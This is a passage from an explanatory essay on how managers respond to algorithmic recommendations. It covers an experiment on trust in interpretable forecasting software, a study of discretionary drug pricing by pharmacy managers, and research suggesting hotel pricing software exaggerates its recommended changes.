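A screen could instead compare the manager's results with the software's. *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 609 online participants decided how many loaves a bread shop should order each day. For 30 rounds, most entered their own order, saw the software's recommendation and chose between the two. Some read an explanation of why the software had been designed as it was, how it calculated its recommendation, or both. Others saw a running total of their own profit beside the profit that the software's orders would have made.

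| | Followed the software | Trust afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| Why it was designed that way | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| How it calculates | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Both explanations | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| Running tally | 48.2% | 4.84 |

People who saw the tally trusted the software most. They followed it more than people who had learned how it worked, but not significantly more often than people who saw only the recommendation (*p* = 0.44). The researchers think that explaining the calculation made participants believe they could do better themselves, much as Tapestry's allocators did with the moving average. Only 8.5% of participants earned more than the software.

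Altintas and colleagues recruited the tally group in September 2022, four months after the others, so some of the difference in trust may be due to different participants. Trust also predicted behavior poorly elsewhere in the experiment. Participants followed the software more often when demand was highly variable than when it was steady (48.3% against 37.5%), but they trusted the software a point less.

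A tally is harder to build for prices, because a retailer sees sales only at the price it charged. Comparing revenue on accepted and overridden recommendations doesn't solve this, because managers may override mostly on difficult items. A retailer could instead let the software set prices in some shops and managers set them in similar shops, and show the total revenue for each group.

A manager could still only use a single total to judge how far to trust the software in general. Separate totals for new products, basics and items on promotion would be more useful for deciding when to override it, since they could show where managers did better than the software.

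### Prices in view and demand behind a click

At Zara, where stock levels were prominent, managers cut prices too readily. Store managers at a Chinese pharmacy chain made the opposite mistake. Liang, Wang and Li (2024), in *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, studied what happened when the chain let managers in ten stores change the prices of 48 non-prescription drugs, which headquarters had previously set. The managers earned a commission on revenue. They made little use of this freedom for two months, then raised the prices of the more expensive drugs by 5.7% on average. Sales of these drugs fell by 7.5%. Revenue fell too, because a 5.7% price rise increases revenue only if sales fall by less than about 5.4%.

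Although revenue fell, profit may have risen. On those averages, it would have risen if the drugs cost the chain more than about 30% of their selling price. But the managers' commission depended on revenue, so they did badly by that measure. The revenue losses were concentrated among less experienced managers and in stores with few competitors nearby.

Iris Wang, one of the researchers, says in Gies College of Business' *Discretionary pricing can lead to reduced revenue* (2024) that managers can immediately see what a higher price does to the margin, but not what it does to demand. The team tested this with online participants, who set prices to maximize revenue. Some saw information about nearby competition and customers' sensitivity to price on the screen, while others had to click a button to see it. Both groups raised prices, but those who had to click raised them more. Repeated decisions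 with immediate feedback also reduced the bias toward higher prices.

The pharmacy result is compatible with the earlier suggestion to hide a model's formula until someone asks for it, because the hidden information here was about customers and competitors, not how a model works. Pricing software could show facts about the market by default and the model's calculations only when the user clicks for them. Wang suggests a simple version, a label on products whose customers are very sensitive to price.

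The study does not test whether people reject bad recommendations, because the lab participants set prices without an algorithm's advice. Its explanation, that people attend to whatever stands out, can also account for both prices that are too low at Zara and prices that are too high in the pharmacies, so it is hard to predict which mistake a new screen will cause.

### Recommendations that allow for reluctant managers

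A different problem at hotels is that managers seldom change prices. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine hotels that received recommended room prices from a revenue management company. The recommendation for a given room and date changed about four times as often as the price, which managers updated about once a month. The researchers argue that the company's software compensates for this reluctance by exaggerating the changes it recommends.

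Suppose a hotel room is priced at €100 and the best price has risen to €110. As in the earlier hotel example, a wrong price loses the hotel the square of the error. Accepting a recommendation takes one click, which is €5 worth of effort for the manager, and working out a price by hand takes €20 worth. The software exaggerates the €10 rise by a fifth and recommends €112.

| Manager's choice | Loss from the wrong price | Effort | Total |
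|---|---|---|---|
| Keep €100 | €100 | €0 | €100 |
| Accept €112 | €4 | €5 | €9 |
| Set €110 by hand | €0 | €20 | €20 |

The manager accepts, and the room is €2 too expensive. If the best price had risen only to €102, leaving the price alone would cost €4, too little to justify the manager's effort of clicking. The company doesn't bear that effort, so it would like managers to make the small changes too, and they are more likely to act when the recommended change is larger.

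In the researchers' model, managers know about the exaggeration and allow for it. The company still can't easily stop exaggerating, because managers who are used to allowing for it would take an unexaggerated €110 to mean about €108 and change prices even less often.

When managers changed a price, they exactly copied the recommendation 84% of the time. When they set a price by hand, they moved it by only 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation. From this behavior, Garcia and colleagues estimate that the software multiplies changes by 1.2 on average, with estimates from 1.05 to 1.5 for individual hotels.

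They could not check this directly because they had no access to the algorithm, according to Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner's 2022 draft. The estimate assumes that managers correctly judge how exaggerated the software's recommendations are. Managers who compromise between their own price and the software's, as people did in the demand-forecasting experiments, would also move by less than 1%, even if none of the recommendations were exaggerated. The study therefore gives a reason to suspect exaggeration but does not prove it.

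A list of drivers would probably not reveal the exaggeration. Suppose a local festival justifies adding €6 to a €100 room price and early bookings justify another €4. If the software multiplies the total change by 1.2 before calculating SHAP values, it multiplies each driver by 1.2 too. The screen would show the festival at +€7.20 and early bookings at +€4.80, which together account for the recommended price of €112. Only a manager who already knew what the festival was worth could object. If the list explained the forecast before the exaggeration, the drivers would bring the price to only €110, and a careful reader could ask where the other €2 came from, but few vendors would have a reason to show that version.

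A hotel could ask the vendor what price the software would set without approval. Garcia and colleagues mention that some companies already let their algorithms change prices within an agreed range. There is no reason to exaggerate a price that nobody has to be persuaded to accept, so a regular gap between the software's automatic prices and its recommendations would be a warning sign.

The exaggeration causes smaller losses than the underlying reluctance to change prices. Garcia and colleagues estimate that managers' decisions reduced the losses from wrong prices by only 1% to 2% compared with never changing prices. Letting the software set every price would have cut those losses by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel, even though it would have ignored what the managers knew. About 80% of that gain would have come from changing prices more often and about 10% from removing the exaggeration.
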